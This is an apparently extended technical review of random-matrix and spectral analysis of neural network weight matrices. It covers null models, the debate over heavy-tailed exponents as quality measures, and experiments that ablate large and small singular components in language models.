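With ν = 3, α is 2.5, in the middle of the range that Borodin and colleagues describe as typical of trained networks. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with the same ν and symmetric Pareto entries (a pure power law above a minimum size), about a dozen entries are large enough to produce outliers. Below ν = 2, the entries have infinite variance and the whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (De Sa, Ahle and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of both effects and lists them among several generic reasons why power-law spectra are so common.

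*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* shows that the spectrum of a layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, resembles that of a random matrix with Pareto entries. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) hypothesizes from such a resemblance that a layer's weights are strongly correlated, because physicists use heavy-tailed random matrices to model strongly correlated systems. But the entries of the Pareto matrix are independent, so the resemblance is equally consistent with uncorrelated weights of very unequal size.

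Shuffling a matrix's entries shows whether its outlying singular values come from correlations between entries or from a few huge entries. Outliers caused by correlations disappear when the entries move to random positions, while those caused by huge entries remain, because a huge entry produces an outlier wherever it sits. Histograms of individual weights make huge entries an unlikely cause for most transformer matrices, as Hodgkinson and colleagues point out, but shuffling tests this for the specific matrix being studied.

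Some outliers survive shuffling the entries of a weight matrix. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks that generalise long after memorising their training data, then lose that ability with still more training. During this late collapse, the shuffled weights developed eigenvalues well beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge, even after allowing for chance fluctuation. The paper calls these outliers correlation traps, although shuffling removes the correlations. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) attributes them to single large entries and proves that a large enough entry leaves an outlier in the shuffled matrix. According to *SETOL* (2025), such outliers can also distort a power-law fit, producing a spurious α.

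Besides oversized entries, a constant offset can also produce outliers that survive shuffling, because shuffling preserves the average entry. The two causes produce different singular vectors. A single large entry gives vectors concentrated on one coordinate, while an offset gives vectors spread evenly over all of them. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* reports that the surviving outliers are often concentrated, which suggests that single large entries cause them in those cases.

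### Products of random matrices

When two random matrices act in turn, some directions happen to get more than average stretching from both and others get less from both, so the product's singular values are more uneven than those of either factor. For two square matrices of side 4,096 with independent entries, random matrix theory gives these figures:

| | One random matrix | Product of two |
|---|---|---|
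| Variance in the largest tenth of components | 31% | 45% |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 607 |
| Participation ratio | 2,048 | 1,365 |

The participation ratio of a product of s such matrices is n/(s + 1), so for ten matrices it would be only 372. Multiplying weights across many layers should therefore produce strong concentration even before training.

The effect is smaller for attention heads, whose query and key matrices are far from square. With GPT-2's dimensions, the first component holds 2.6 percent of the variance in one random matrix and 3.2 percent in the product of two. It holds 5 percent in Lee's median GPT-2 head, which is nearly double the share in a single random matrix and about one and a half times the share in the product, the correct baseline.

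Most GPT-2 heads are also close to random on another measure, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue (squared singular value). *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports a ratio of about 4 for most heads, compared with about 5 for random query and key matrices of the same shape.

### Random walks and smooth data

PCA can find a dominant direction even in a process that has none. Suppose a vector of d weights starts at zero and takes n random steps, each independent of the others and with mean zero. If d is much larger than n, the first component from PCA on the n positions holds 61 percent of the variance, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent.

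Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive these shares. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so the only structure left in the data comes from adding them up. The reverse of adding up is taking differences between neighbouring positions. Multiplying the matrix that takes these differences by its own transpose gives a matrix with 2s on the diagonal (apart from one corner) and −1s beside it. For large n its eigenvectors are cosine waves along the time axis, with eigenvalues

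2(1 − cos(πk/n)) ≈ π²k²/n²

Adding up inverts these eigenvalues, so the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, which gives

share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

Twelve components hold 95 percent of the variance and 66 hold 99 percent, even though the steps that produced them have no preferred direction. The spectrum follows a power law with β = 1 and α = 1.5, a steeper decay than in nearly all the fits to trained weight matrices.

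The result holds for any step distribution with mean zero and finite variance, provided the steps can vary in many more directions than there are steps. Momentum doesn't change the limiting shares of variance. A constant drift adds its variance to the first component, and the other components still behave like those of a random walk. A pull towards a fixed point eventually flattens the top of the spectrum. If each step removes a fraction a of the distance to that point, the flattening begins after roughly 1/(2a) steps, or about 500 steps for a = 0.001.

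Real training partly resembles a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, at every step during three stretches of 1,500 steps. The variances of all components except the first generally matched those of a random walk, so their rapid decay is not evidence of organised movement. The first component's variance was larger than in a random walk, especially at the end of training, which shows that the network moved in a consistent direction over long stretches.

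The cosine waves make such data easy to misread. Plotted over time, the first component moves steadily from one side to the other, and the second swings out and comes back. In *the purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about this effect, the writer describes seeing similar curves from a procedure that samples network weights and concluding that it must be drifting in some hidden direction. Simulating a random walk later showed that the curves can appear without one. The writer has also seen people interpret these curves in layer-by-layer activations as one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks and fades. A commenter adds that when a process really does develop in stages, the curves' turning points may line up with those stages, so a familiar shape doesn't make the data meaningless.

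This random-walk null applies to ordered data, such as checkpoints from one run, a chain of models each fine-tuned from the last, or activations from layer to layer. It doesn't explain the spectrum of a single weight matrix, because the rows are not successive positions in a walk. It also doesn't explain the few directions that Xu found above the boundary in training runs, because Xu decomposed the updates themselves, and the updates of a random walk have no dominant component.

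Related artefacts appear wherever data are smooth. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis", which shows that PCA of smooth or time-shifted signals produces oscillating components even when the signals do not oscillate. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response, but at a slightly different time. A small shift τ turns the response z(t) into approximately z(t) + τz′(t), so PCA finds a second component shaped like the derivative, although there is only one underlying signal. Slowly drifting series cause the same problem in economics. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn that spurious relationships can appear even if this persistence is mild and affects only a small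 proportion of the series.

### Which null model answers which objection?

Each null model keeps some properties of the data and scrambles the rest. If the real result clearly differs from the scrambled one, the properties the null model kept are not enough to explain it.

| Null model | Keeps | Scrambles | Alternative it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all entries | Every value, including the average and the largest | Positions | An offset or oversized entries alone |
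| Parallel analysis | The values within each column | Relations between columns | Columns of unequal size |
| Fresh initial weights | Shape, initial distribution and any multiplication of matrices | Everything training did | Unevenness already present before training |
| Simulated random walk or phase randomisation | Smoothness over time | Coordinated movement | Smoothness alone |
| Random vectors, same spectrum | All singular values | Directions | A finding about directions that follows from sizes alone |

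For a query-key product, the analyst should shuffle the entries of the query and key matrices separately, then multiply the shuffled matrices. Shuffling the product's own entries would destroy its low rank and the extra unevenness in singular values that comes from multiplying matrices, so even untrained heads would differ from the baseline.

Shuffling a whole matrix also erases differences in scale between columns. Suppose the entries are independent, but a tenth of the columns have five times the standard deviation of the others. Those columns contain 74 percent of the variance, so the top tenth of the components must hold at least that much. After a full shuffle, the top components' share falls to about 31 percent. This large drop could be mistaken for evidence that the original entries were correlated. Folding learned gains into a weight matrix can create such column differences.

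Parallel analysis addresses this problem. SOCR, a collection of statistics course materials from the University of Michigan, lists it among the methods for choosing how many components to keep. In its permutation form, the analyst shuffles each column separately, repeats this many times, and keeps the k-th component if its eigenvalue exceeds the k-th eigenvalue of nearly all the shuffled copies. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* uses a similar test on a small table with three columns. For each component, the p-value is the fraction of 10,000 permutations in which that component's share of the variance was larger. Far fewer permutations are enough for a large weight matrix, because its spectrum barely changes from one shuffle to the next. Parallel analysis can miss weaker components that are real when the first component is dominant, because less variance is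 left for the rest.

Permutation tests fail on random walks. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests them to guard against being fooled, but shuffling each coordinate over time destroys the smoothness that caused the concentration. The shuffled data have a nearly flat spectrum when d is much larger than n, so a first component with 61 percent of the variance would appear highly significant. That result would show only that the positions are not independent of one another. *Frequency-Resolved Dynamic Functional Connectivity Reveals Scale-Stable Features of Connectivity-States*, a brain-imaging study, uses phase randomisation alongside shuffling for this reason. Phase randomisation keeps the strength of each frequency in a series but removes the way different series vary together. For a training run, an analyst could instead flip the sign of each update at random before adding them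 up, which preserves the step sizes but removes any consistent drift.

Initial weights are the natural baseline for a single matrix. Released models rarely include them, but fresh draws from the same distribution work equally well for comparing spectra. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 initialisations of a 512 by 512 layer to see how widely the fitted α varies before training, which is safer than comparing with one draw. This baseline cannot separate what the model learned from other effects of training, such as the effect of weight decay on attention products. Separating them would require training a second model with the same settings on scrambled data.

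Another control keeps the real matrix's singular values but replaces its singular vectors with random ones. It tests claims about directions, for example that the leading singular vectors align with activations or correspond to recognisable topics. If the random vectors score just as well as the real ones, the claim fails. This control cannot test whether the spectrum is unusual, because it has the same spectrum as the real matrix.

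Mason-Williams and colleagues built each layer of their networks from random singular vectors and a chosen spectrum, with α between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. They then trained only the vectors, holding the singular values fixed, and report that networks can generalise well with arbitrary average exponents. The spectrum of such a trained network is the same as it was before training, when the layers did nothing useful.

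## Does the exponent say how well a model was trained?

Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the spectrum in advance. In ordinary training the singular values are free to change, so their final exponent might still carry information about how the run went. Charles Martin, a machine-learning consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, have argued since 2018 that it does. According to their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, good training builds correlations of many sizes into the weights, these correlations give the spectrum a heavy tail, and a smaller α generally indicates a better layer. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool built on the theory, fits α to each layer by the method of Clauset and colleagues. It needs no data beyond the weights.

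### Phases from random to heavy-tailed

In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney treat a trained matrix as noise plus a learned signal. They sort spectra into "5+1" phases by how much the signal has replaced the noise, with the extra phase representing a failure.

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Follows the Marchenko-Pastur law |
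| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues spill over the edge of the bulk |
| Bulk+spikes | An intact bulk with clear outliers |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk loses its sharp edge and a tail begins |
| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko-Pastur curve fits, and the tail resembles a power law |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues fall to zero |

Their example of an early phase is LeNet5, a 1998 design for reading handwritten digits, which they retrained. In one 2,450 by 500 layer, the Marchenko-Pastur law fitted the eigenvalues up to about 3.5. A few more lay between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reached 25. They found no good Marchenko-Pastur fit in a 4,096 by 1,000 layer of AlexNet. They concluded that eigenvalue size separates signal from noise in small, old networks but not in large, modern ones. But the retrained LeNet5 classified 99.25 percent of its test digits correctly, so a network can perform well without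 a heavy tail, at least on an easy task.

Their main experiment trained MiniAlexNet with batch sizes from 500 images down to 2. As the batches got smaller, the spectra moved from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. But if every run makes the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates as a batch size of 500, so the heavier tail may partly come from the extra updates.

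### Predicting accuracy without data

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021) is the best-known test of the theory. It compared summaries of the weights of hundreds of published networks, mostly image classifiers, with the networks' previously reported accuracies. Two of the summaries, the logarithm of the sum of squared weights and the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, measure only size, and each is averaged over layers. A third, the weighted α, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging. Lower values should go with better models. The table gives the R² of each summary against reported test error in four families of image classifiers.

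| Family | Models | Sum of squared weights | Largest eigenvalue | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The weighted α did best on the two ResNet families, including the only family with more than six models. The largest eigenvalue alone did best on the other two. On ResNet and DenseNet, every score, even the plain sum of squared weights, ranked the models perfectly by accuracy. The more accurate models in such families are mostly the deeper ones, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would rank them well.

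Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the unweighted average of α predicts trends within a family less well than the weighted average does. Their figures for GPT-2 show that α can contribute very little to changes in the weighted score. From the medium model to the largest, XL, the weighted α fell by about 26 percent, from 9.74 to 7.17, and the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue also fell by about 26 percent, from 2.58 to 1.92. The paper describes the average α as decreasing with size, but it hardly changed, at 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large and 3.81 for XL.

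The best evidence for α on its own comes from comparing GPT, OpenAI's first GPT model, with GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text. The size measures and the weighted α both wrongly ranked GPT higher, and its weighted α of 7.01 placed it above even GPT-2 XL. Only the unweighted α ranked the two correctly. It reached 12 in some of GPT's layers but never exceeded 6 in GPT-2 small. However, the training text was not the only difference, because OpenAI also moved the normalisation step in GPT-2 from after each sub-layer to before it.

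The largest GPT-2 models had more layers with unusually high α than the smaller ones. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were too large for their training data. Later research on how to divide computing power between model size and data also concluded that large language models of that period were trained on too little text. But treating high α as a sign of poor training makes the theory hard to refute. DenseNet classifies images well even though α is as high as 8 in some layers, and Martin and colleagues conclude that those layers are poorly optimised.

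A wider regression over 108 models slightly favoured the scores based on α, but it included only architectures whose scores correlated positively with test error. This excluded the clearest failures from the comparison.

Accuracy can also be predicted from weights without fitting a power law. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple statistics of the weights to predict accuracy in a collection of 120,000 small image classifiers, with an R² above 0.98. Martin and colleagues reply that results from such small networks may not extend to large ones. The tasks also differ, because the predictor was first trained on networks of known accuracy, while α needs no such examples.

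### Why would 2 be special?

In *SETOL*, Martin and Christopher Hinrichs report that α falls between 2 and 6 in 80 to 90 percent of layers in large, well-trained networks, and they call 2 the ideal value. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) also describes an α near 2 as the practical optimum. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, values below 2 indicate overfitting. The paper describes 2 as a hard cut-off and the upper limit of 5 or 6 as looser and dependent on the matrix's shape.

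These limits have shifted over time. Martin and colleagues reported that nearly all the exponents in the first networks they studied lay between 1.5 and 5, but in the same paper they expected well-trained networks to fall between 2 and 4. The upper limit of 6 comes from random matrices with heavy-tailed entries. When ν, the exponent of the entries' tail, is between 2 and 4, α should in theory be between 2 and 3, but in matrices of realistic size the fitted α can be as high as 6. The limit therefore reflects how the fit behaves on finite matrices, and Martin and Hinrichs call any α above 6 uninformative.

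For a density proportional to λ^(−α), the mean of the eigenvalues becomes infinite at α = 2. Martin and Hinrichs write that the variance becomes infinite below 2, but this happens at 3. The mean matters more here because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared weights. Below 2, the share of that sum held by the first few components no longer shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows, but this does not show that a layer with α = 2 has learned best.

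*SETOL* gives a theoretical argument that treats a trained layer as a "teacher" and calculates how closely "student" matrices with a similar spectrum would match it on average. The resulting quality score depends on the eigenvalues in the tail. The derivation assumes that the components that generalise to new data lie in the tail, and that the tail's eigenvalues multiply to 1. Martin and Hinrichs tested both assumptions on a small three-layer network, and the second on large pretrained models as well. They report that both hold best when α is at or just above 2.

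That agreement is some support, but the second condition depends on how the matrix is scaled. Doubling every weight multiplies each eigenvalue by 4, so the product of 100 tail eigenvalues grows by a factor of 4^100, while α stays the same. An analyst therefore has to choose a normalisation before testing the condition. The theory also takes the trained spectrum as its input, so it does not show that training should lead to an α of 2. And because the score depends only on eigenvalues, a randomly rotated copy of the layer would get the same score even though it would be useless to the model.

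A different reading treats α as a graded measure of sparsity. A list of numbers is sparse in the strict sense if all but a few are zero, which is not true of the singular values of trained weight matrices. The graded version asks how fast the error shrinks as we keep more components. Under a pure power law with α below 2 in a very large matrix, the share of variance left after the first r components is roughly proportional to

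r^(−(2 − α)/(α − 1))

At α = 1.5, the error falls as 1/r, where r is the number of components kept, so keeping twice as many halves the error. As α approaches 1, the error vanishes after a handful of components, which is sparsity in the ordinary sense. At α = 2, the exponent on r reaches zero, so keeping a few more components hardly reduces the error.

The value 2 then marks the border between sparse and dense spectra, but most trained layers are on the dense side. The analogy comes from random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, which transformer weight matrices mostly lack. Sparsity also seems an unlikely reason for α to predict quality, because the largest eigenvalue predicts it about as well and does not describe how the other eigenvalues decay. A bolder conjecture is that heavy-tailed noise inside a network would favour discrete representations over continuous ones.

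### Ranking the parts of one model

Some engineers use α more modestly, to decide which layers of a single model to treat differently. Pruning, for example, sets weights to zero to make a model smaller, and most methods remove the same fraction from every layer. *AlphaPruning* (2024) instead bases the fraction on the shape of each layer's spectrum and removes less from layers with heavier tails. Lu, Zhou and colleagues used it to remove 80 percent of the weights of LLaMA-7B and report that the model still predicted text reasonably well.

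Others use α to set a separate learning rate for each layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite AlphaLoRA and HTMuon. AlphaLoRA distributes LoRA experts (small trainable matrices added to a frozen model) among layers according to how well trained each layer appears. HTMuon adjusts the Muon optimiser to favour heavier-tailed spectra.

In these uses, α only has to rank layers that share an architecture, a dataset and a training run, so it can be useful even if 2 is not the ideal value. A good pruning result doesn't show that α measures training quality, since a layer may tolerate pruning because it contributes little to the model's output.

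The ranking failed for single attention heads. Borodin and colleagues took OLMo 2 models further trained on mathematics and reset their heads to their state before that training, a few at a time, while tracking accuracy on GSM8K. A score that identified the unimportant heads would let them reset many before accuracy dropped. Ordering the heads by α, or by how well a power law fitted, worked about as well as a random order. A score comparing how far each head moved during the mathematics training and during training on ordinary text worked much better.

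Martin and Hinrichs write that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which measures how closely the power law fits, is often a better guide than α for transformers. He et al. stop training when this distance is furthest below a threshold, which is roughly when the power law fits best. But in the feed-forward matrices that Borodin et al. studied, the fit got worse as the training budget grew and the models improved, so a rule that prefers the best fit would have favoured the weaker models. The two studies looked at different matrices in models of very different sizes, so both findings may be correct. If they are, the distance cannot serve as a general measure of model quality.

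### Independent tests

Mahoney also co-wrote *AlphaPruning* and the paper by Hodgkinson and colleagues, which describes power laws in weight spectra as unusually strong indicators of model quality. Researchers outside this group have had less success confirming the theory.

Thamm and colleagues tested for the power laws themselves with two methods, and both gave evidence against a power law in most of the cases they examined. One was the Hill estimator, which calculates the exponent from different stretches of the tail and should give a steady value for a true power law. The other was to calculate p-values for power-law fits. Martin and Hinrichs answer that such failures are likely when the analyst does not estimate the exponent and the cut-off together. Estimating them together gives the best single fit, but it does not make the exponent steady along the tail. In *SETOL*'s illustration,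 a layer of the image classifier VGG19, two cut-offs fit almost equally well, but Martin and Hinrichs count only one as good.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) provides a direct counterexample to the claim that α shows how well a model was trained. The study compared standard models with versions that replaced layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, with DyT, a function that keeps every number within fixed bounds. The models came in five sizes and were trained on 1 million or 118 million tokens. In the 64-million-parameter model, DyT lowered the average α from 5.37 to 3.14 with the smaller dataset and from 4.18 to 2.76 with the larger. At another size, with 118 million tokens, 92.2 percent of the DyT model's layers had an α below 6, compared with 63.6 percent in the standard model. The DyT model was better trained by the theory's standards, but its loss on held-out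 text was 27.9 percent higher.

The percentages need some caution because the mean, median and percentage reported for the smallest DyT model cannot all describe the same set of layers. The training runs were also very short. But the lower averages show that changing the architecture can change α substantially, which weakens the comparison between GPT and GPT-2 small. The standard model's α fell from 5.37 to 4.18 with more data, as the theory predicts, though this may only mean that α tracks the amount of training.

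Borodin and colleagues conclude from their pretraining runs that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. Their data show that it is not sufficient, since the models kept improving after the tail had formed. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because every model they tested had such a tail in its feed-forward matrices, so they had no model without one to compare. LeNet5 and the networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with fixed spectra suggest that other kinds of network do not need a particular exponent.

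Mason-Williams and colleagues raise a further objection: someone can rewrite a network's weights without changing what it computes, and data-free scores such as α may change. A transformer's value and attention-output matrices make this easy to see. For any invertible matrix R,

(O_h R⁻¹)(R V_h) = O_h V_h

so the head behaves exactly as before. But if V_h has full rank, R can be chosen to give R V_h any positive singular values at all, and so any α. A defender can reply that training does not choose R arbitrarily. Weight decay, for instance, pushes the two matrices towards sharing their product evenly, so α may still be informative among models trained by the same recipe. That reply gives up comparisons between models trained differently, which Martin and colleagues also advise treating with caution when the architectures differ.

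### What one layer's α supports

Suppose WeightWatcher reports an α of 2.5 for a feed-forward matrix, fitted to the largest 300 of its 4,096 eigenvalues. If the fit is good, the largest eigenvalue is about 45 times the 300th, and the values in between fall steadily on log-log axes. The fit excludes the other 3,796 eigenvalues, so α does not determine the share of variance in the top components. The standard error is about 0.09 even before allowing for the choice of cut-off, so a neighbouring layer with an α of 2.6 is not measurably different.

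Comparing a layer's spectrum with its spectrum at an earlier checkpoint, using the same cut-off rule, would show whether the top of the spectrum has become steeper. Among several runs of the same training recipe, a lower α may well go with a lower loss, but anyone with held-out text can measure the loss directly.

Extreme values of α are mainly a reason to look more closely. An α above 6 can mean that the layer is nearly random or that no power law fits it, and a plot of the spectrum will usually show which. An α below 2 may indicate overfitting, but a few oversized weights can also distort the fit. Martin and Hinrichs also warn that noise in the data or labels can make α spuriously small. Shuffling the matrix's entries will reveal any oversized weights, but confirming overfitting requires a test on new data.

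## Do the largest components do most of the work?

Singular values describe a weight matrix on its own, but a component affects the output only if the layer's inputs have some length along its right singular vector. For an input x, component k adds σ_k(v_k·x) to the output along u_k. Because the u's are perpendicular, the average squared length of the output is a plain sum:

average of ‖Wx‖² = σ₁²c₁ + σ₂²c₂ + σ₃²c₃ + …

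Here C is again the average of x xᵀ, and c_k = v_kᵀCv_k is the average squared input along v_k (the input variance along v_k, if the inputs have mean zero). The share of variance p_k depends only on the squared singular values σ², not on c_k.

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and its inputs have variance 0.01 along v₁ and 100 along v₂.

| Component | Weight variance σ² | Input variance c | Output variance σ²c |
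|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 (99%) | 0.01 | 1 (1%) |
| Second | 1 (1%) | 100 | 100 (99%) |

By the Eckart-Young theorem, the first component gives the best rank-one approximation of the matrix. Keeping only that component preserves 99 percent of the weight variance but loses 99 percent of the output variance. *When Are the Most Informative Components for Inference Also the Principal Components?* (Nadakuditi, 2013) makes a similar point about signals obscured by noise. The Eckart-Young theorem shows how best to approximate a matrix at a given rank, which is a different problem from recovering the signal in it.

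The output can also be more concentrated than the weights. This happens if training aligns the largest components with the strongest input directions, so that c_k falls along with σ_k². With 4,096 components and both σ_k² and c_k proportional to 1/k, the first component has 11 percent of the weight variance and 61 percent of the output variance. The first components can therefore be more or less important than the weight spectrum indicates, and only data about the inputs can show which.

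Output variance isn't the same as importance either, because later layers may ignore some of it. The last matrix of a language model gives every possible next token a score, and adding the same number to all the scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A component that adds such a constant could account for most of that matrix's output variance without affecting a single prediction. For small changes near a minimum of the loss, removing component k raises the loss by roughly

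½ σ_k² c_k h_k

where h_k is the curvature of the loss along u_k, treated here as the same for every input. Removing many components at once adds cross terms, and the changes may no longer be small. Researchers who want to know what a component contributes to the model therefore usually remove it and measure the damage.

### Removing a tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues did this after checking whether the components line up with the activations. They used BERT (an early transformer from Google), the 410-million-parameter Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. For each right singular vector, they computed its largest cosine similarity with any eigenvector of the activation covariance, which they estimated from Wikipedia text or books.

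The overlap was high mainly where the singular values lay outside the Marchenko-Pastur range. In the up projection of BERT's block 10, it exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. The overlap expected by chance in BERT's 768 dimensions is about 0.12. The query, key and value matrices in block 10 of Pythia and Llama also had large outliers with high overlap, while the attention-output matrices had neither.

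Among the smallest singular values, they found aligned components in Pythia's up and down projections and in Llama's gate, up, key and value matrices. None of these matrices is square, so the Marchenko-Pastur range has a lower edge well above zero, and outliers can fall below it.

High overlap shows that a singular vector is not arbitrary, but it does not determine c_k, because a match with any eigenvector counts, including one along which the inputs barely vary. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement for *SMoA* in three layers of Llama-2-7B and found higher overlap for singular values beyond the edge of the bulk. They call these values the tail and use the result to argue that low-rank adapters miss useful directions after the first r. But those directions have the smaller singular values, so alignment among large outliers is weak evidence about them.

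For the removal test, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by rank. They picked one type of matrix, set one group of its singular values to zero in every block, and measured the rise in perplexity on book text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

Removing the largest tenth of the components did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller components did less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up and down projections, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing any of several groups in the middle.

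Part of the difference between matrix types comes from their shapes. The smallest tenth of the components holds less than 0.1 percent of the weight variance in a random square matrix, but about 3.3 percent in a random matrix with the 1:4 shape of Pythia's feed-forward matrices. Shape cannot explain why the smallest tenth matters more than the middle groups of the same matrix, since each middle group holds more weight variance. The smallest components must have stronger inputs or a greater effect on later layers.

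### How a small component can matter

Staats and colleagues suggest that training can lower a singular value to reduce one direction's influence relative to the others. A random matrix of 1:4 shape, scaled so that its average squared singular value is 1, has smallest singular values of about 0.5. If training lowers one of them to 0.25, that component has a sixteenth of the average weight variance. But if the input variance along its direction is 50 times the typical value, the component still contributes about three times the average output variance. Setting its singular value to zero would remove this contribution entirely, whereas training only reduced it.

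A layer that evened out its inputs completely would have σ_k proportional to 1/√c_k. The strongest input would then pass through the smallest component, and all components would contribute equally to the output, however steep the weight spectrum was. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper by Staats and colleagues adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors with small singular values can carry more information than vectors with larger ones.

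In block 10 of Pythia, the large components overlapped with the activations after only 1,000 updates, while the smallest components of the up and down projections gained most of their overlap late in pretraining. In block 15, however, the smallest components of the down projection had no notable overlap even at the end of pretraining.

A component can also matter even if training did not change it. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues describe two small networks that classified images into ten categories. One was trained normally and reached 53.5 percent accuracy. The other was trained with its first two weight matrices frozen at their random initial values and reached 46 percent. The researchers then removed components from those two matrices in each network that accounted for 80 percent of the sum of the singular values. The normal network's accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, while the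 frozen network's fell to chance.

The frozen matrices had learned nothing, but the later layers had learned to use their outputs. A component's agreement with the Marchenko-Pastur law is therefore poor evidence that deleting it is safe. The normally trained network was more robust than the one with frozen matrices, perhaps because training had concentrated the information it used in fewer components.

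### Do small components help or hurt?

Two findings about language models seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues (2023) improved models' accuracy on some tasks by removing small components from selected matrices and layers, sometimes more than 90 percent of a matrix's components. Hsu and colleagues (2022) found the small components essential when compressing models already fine-tuned for a task. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Rank Collapse*, cite work consistent with the first finding, in which removing relatively small singular values maintained or improved performance.

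Staats and colleagues propose that the timing of fine-tuning explains the difference. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one tenth of the components from all matrices except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning.

When they removed the smallest tenth of the components before fine-tuning, final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between five training runs, but removing it after fine-tuning sharply lowered accuracy. Removing the largest tenth lowered accuracy in both cases, to near chance after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small components. This would explain why Hsu and colleagues, who had already fine-tuned, saw damage, while Sharma and colleagues, who had not, saw gains.

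The experiment is confounded, though, because a model that loses components before fine-tuning can compensate during fine-tuning, while one that loses them afterwards cannot. The result could mean that fine-tuning stores its changes in small components, or only that further training easily repairs their loss. It would help to add a third condition in which the smallest tenth is removed after fine-tuning and the model is then briefly fine-tuned again. If accuracy returned almost immediately, repair would be enough to explain the result.

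The Pythia results also fit the proposal badly. Pythia was not fine-tuned, yet removing the smallest tenth of the components in its up and down projections raised perplexity more than removing middle groups did. Small components can therefore matter in a model that was only pretrained, at least in those matrices and as measured by perplexity.

*Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, an online project report, describes the effects of removing components from DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on the language-understanding tasks in the GLUE collection. The smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning, but became less important with longer training. If fine-tuning simply stored a task in the smallest components, longer training should not make them less important. Results "after fine-tuning" can therefore depend on how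 long the model was trained, and a test at only one point in training cannot show this change.

In the preprint, Staats and colleagues extend the idea to alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Alignment can lower performance on some tasks, so they suggest that removing small components may improve accuracy by erasing part of the alignment. BERT had no such training, so the BoolQ test provides no direct evidence for this. In the NeurIPS abstract, they claim only that the smallest tenth "can be the third most influential part of the spectrum" after fine-tuning.

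The two earlier studies also differ in which components they removed. A search through individual matrices can find one whose small components interfere with a particular task, even if removing small components from every matrix hurts performance. This difference could explain much of the conflict between the studies, even if fine-tuning plays no role. To test the role of fine-tuning directly, one could remove the same components from a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, without training either model afterward.

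### Removing the top one percent

Removing a tenth of a spectrum is a coarse test. Shihab and colleagues removed only the top 1 percent of components from the query and key matrices of each head, in the layers they had chosen because their spectra were concentrated. They tested all four of their models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science questions, reading and other reasoning.

Deleting components also shrinks the matrix, so lower scores might reflect only the size of the change and not its direction. Several control edits address this. The table gives Llama's average score over the five benchmarks when layers 16 to 24 were edited.

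| Edit to Llama-3.1-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9 |
| Delete the top 1 percent of components | 35.1 |
| Make a change with the same singular values in random directions | 54.8 |
| Keep the top components' energy but rotate their directions | 50.9 |
| Perturb other directions, matching the scale of the activations | 54.4 |
| Delete the same number of the smallest components | 57.3 |

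The comparison with random directions is the most informative because both edits change the weights by the same amount, measured by the sum of squared differences. Deleting the top components lowered the score by 23 points, while the random edit lowered it by 3. The deletion did more damage than the average of five random edits in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. The damage therefore depends on the components' learned directions, not only on their size.

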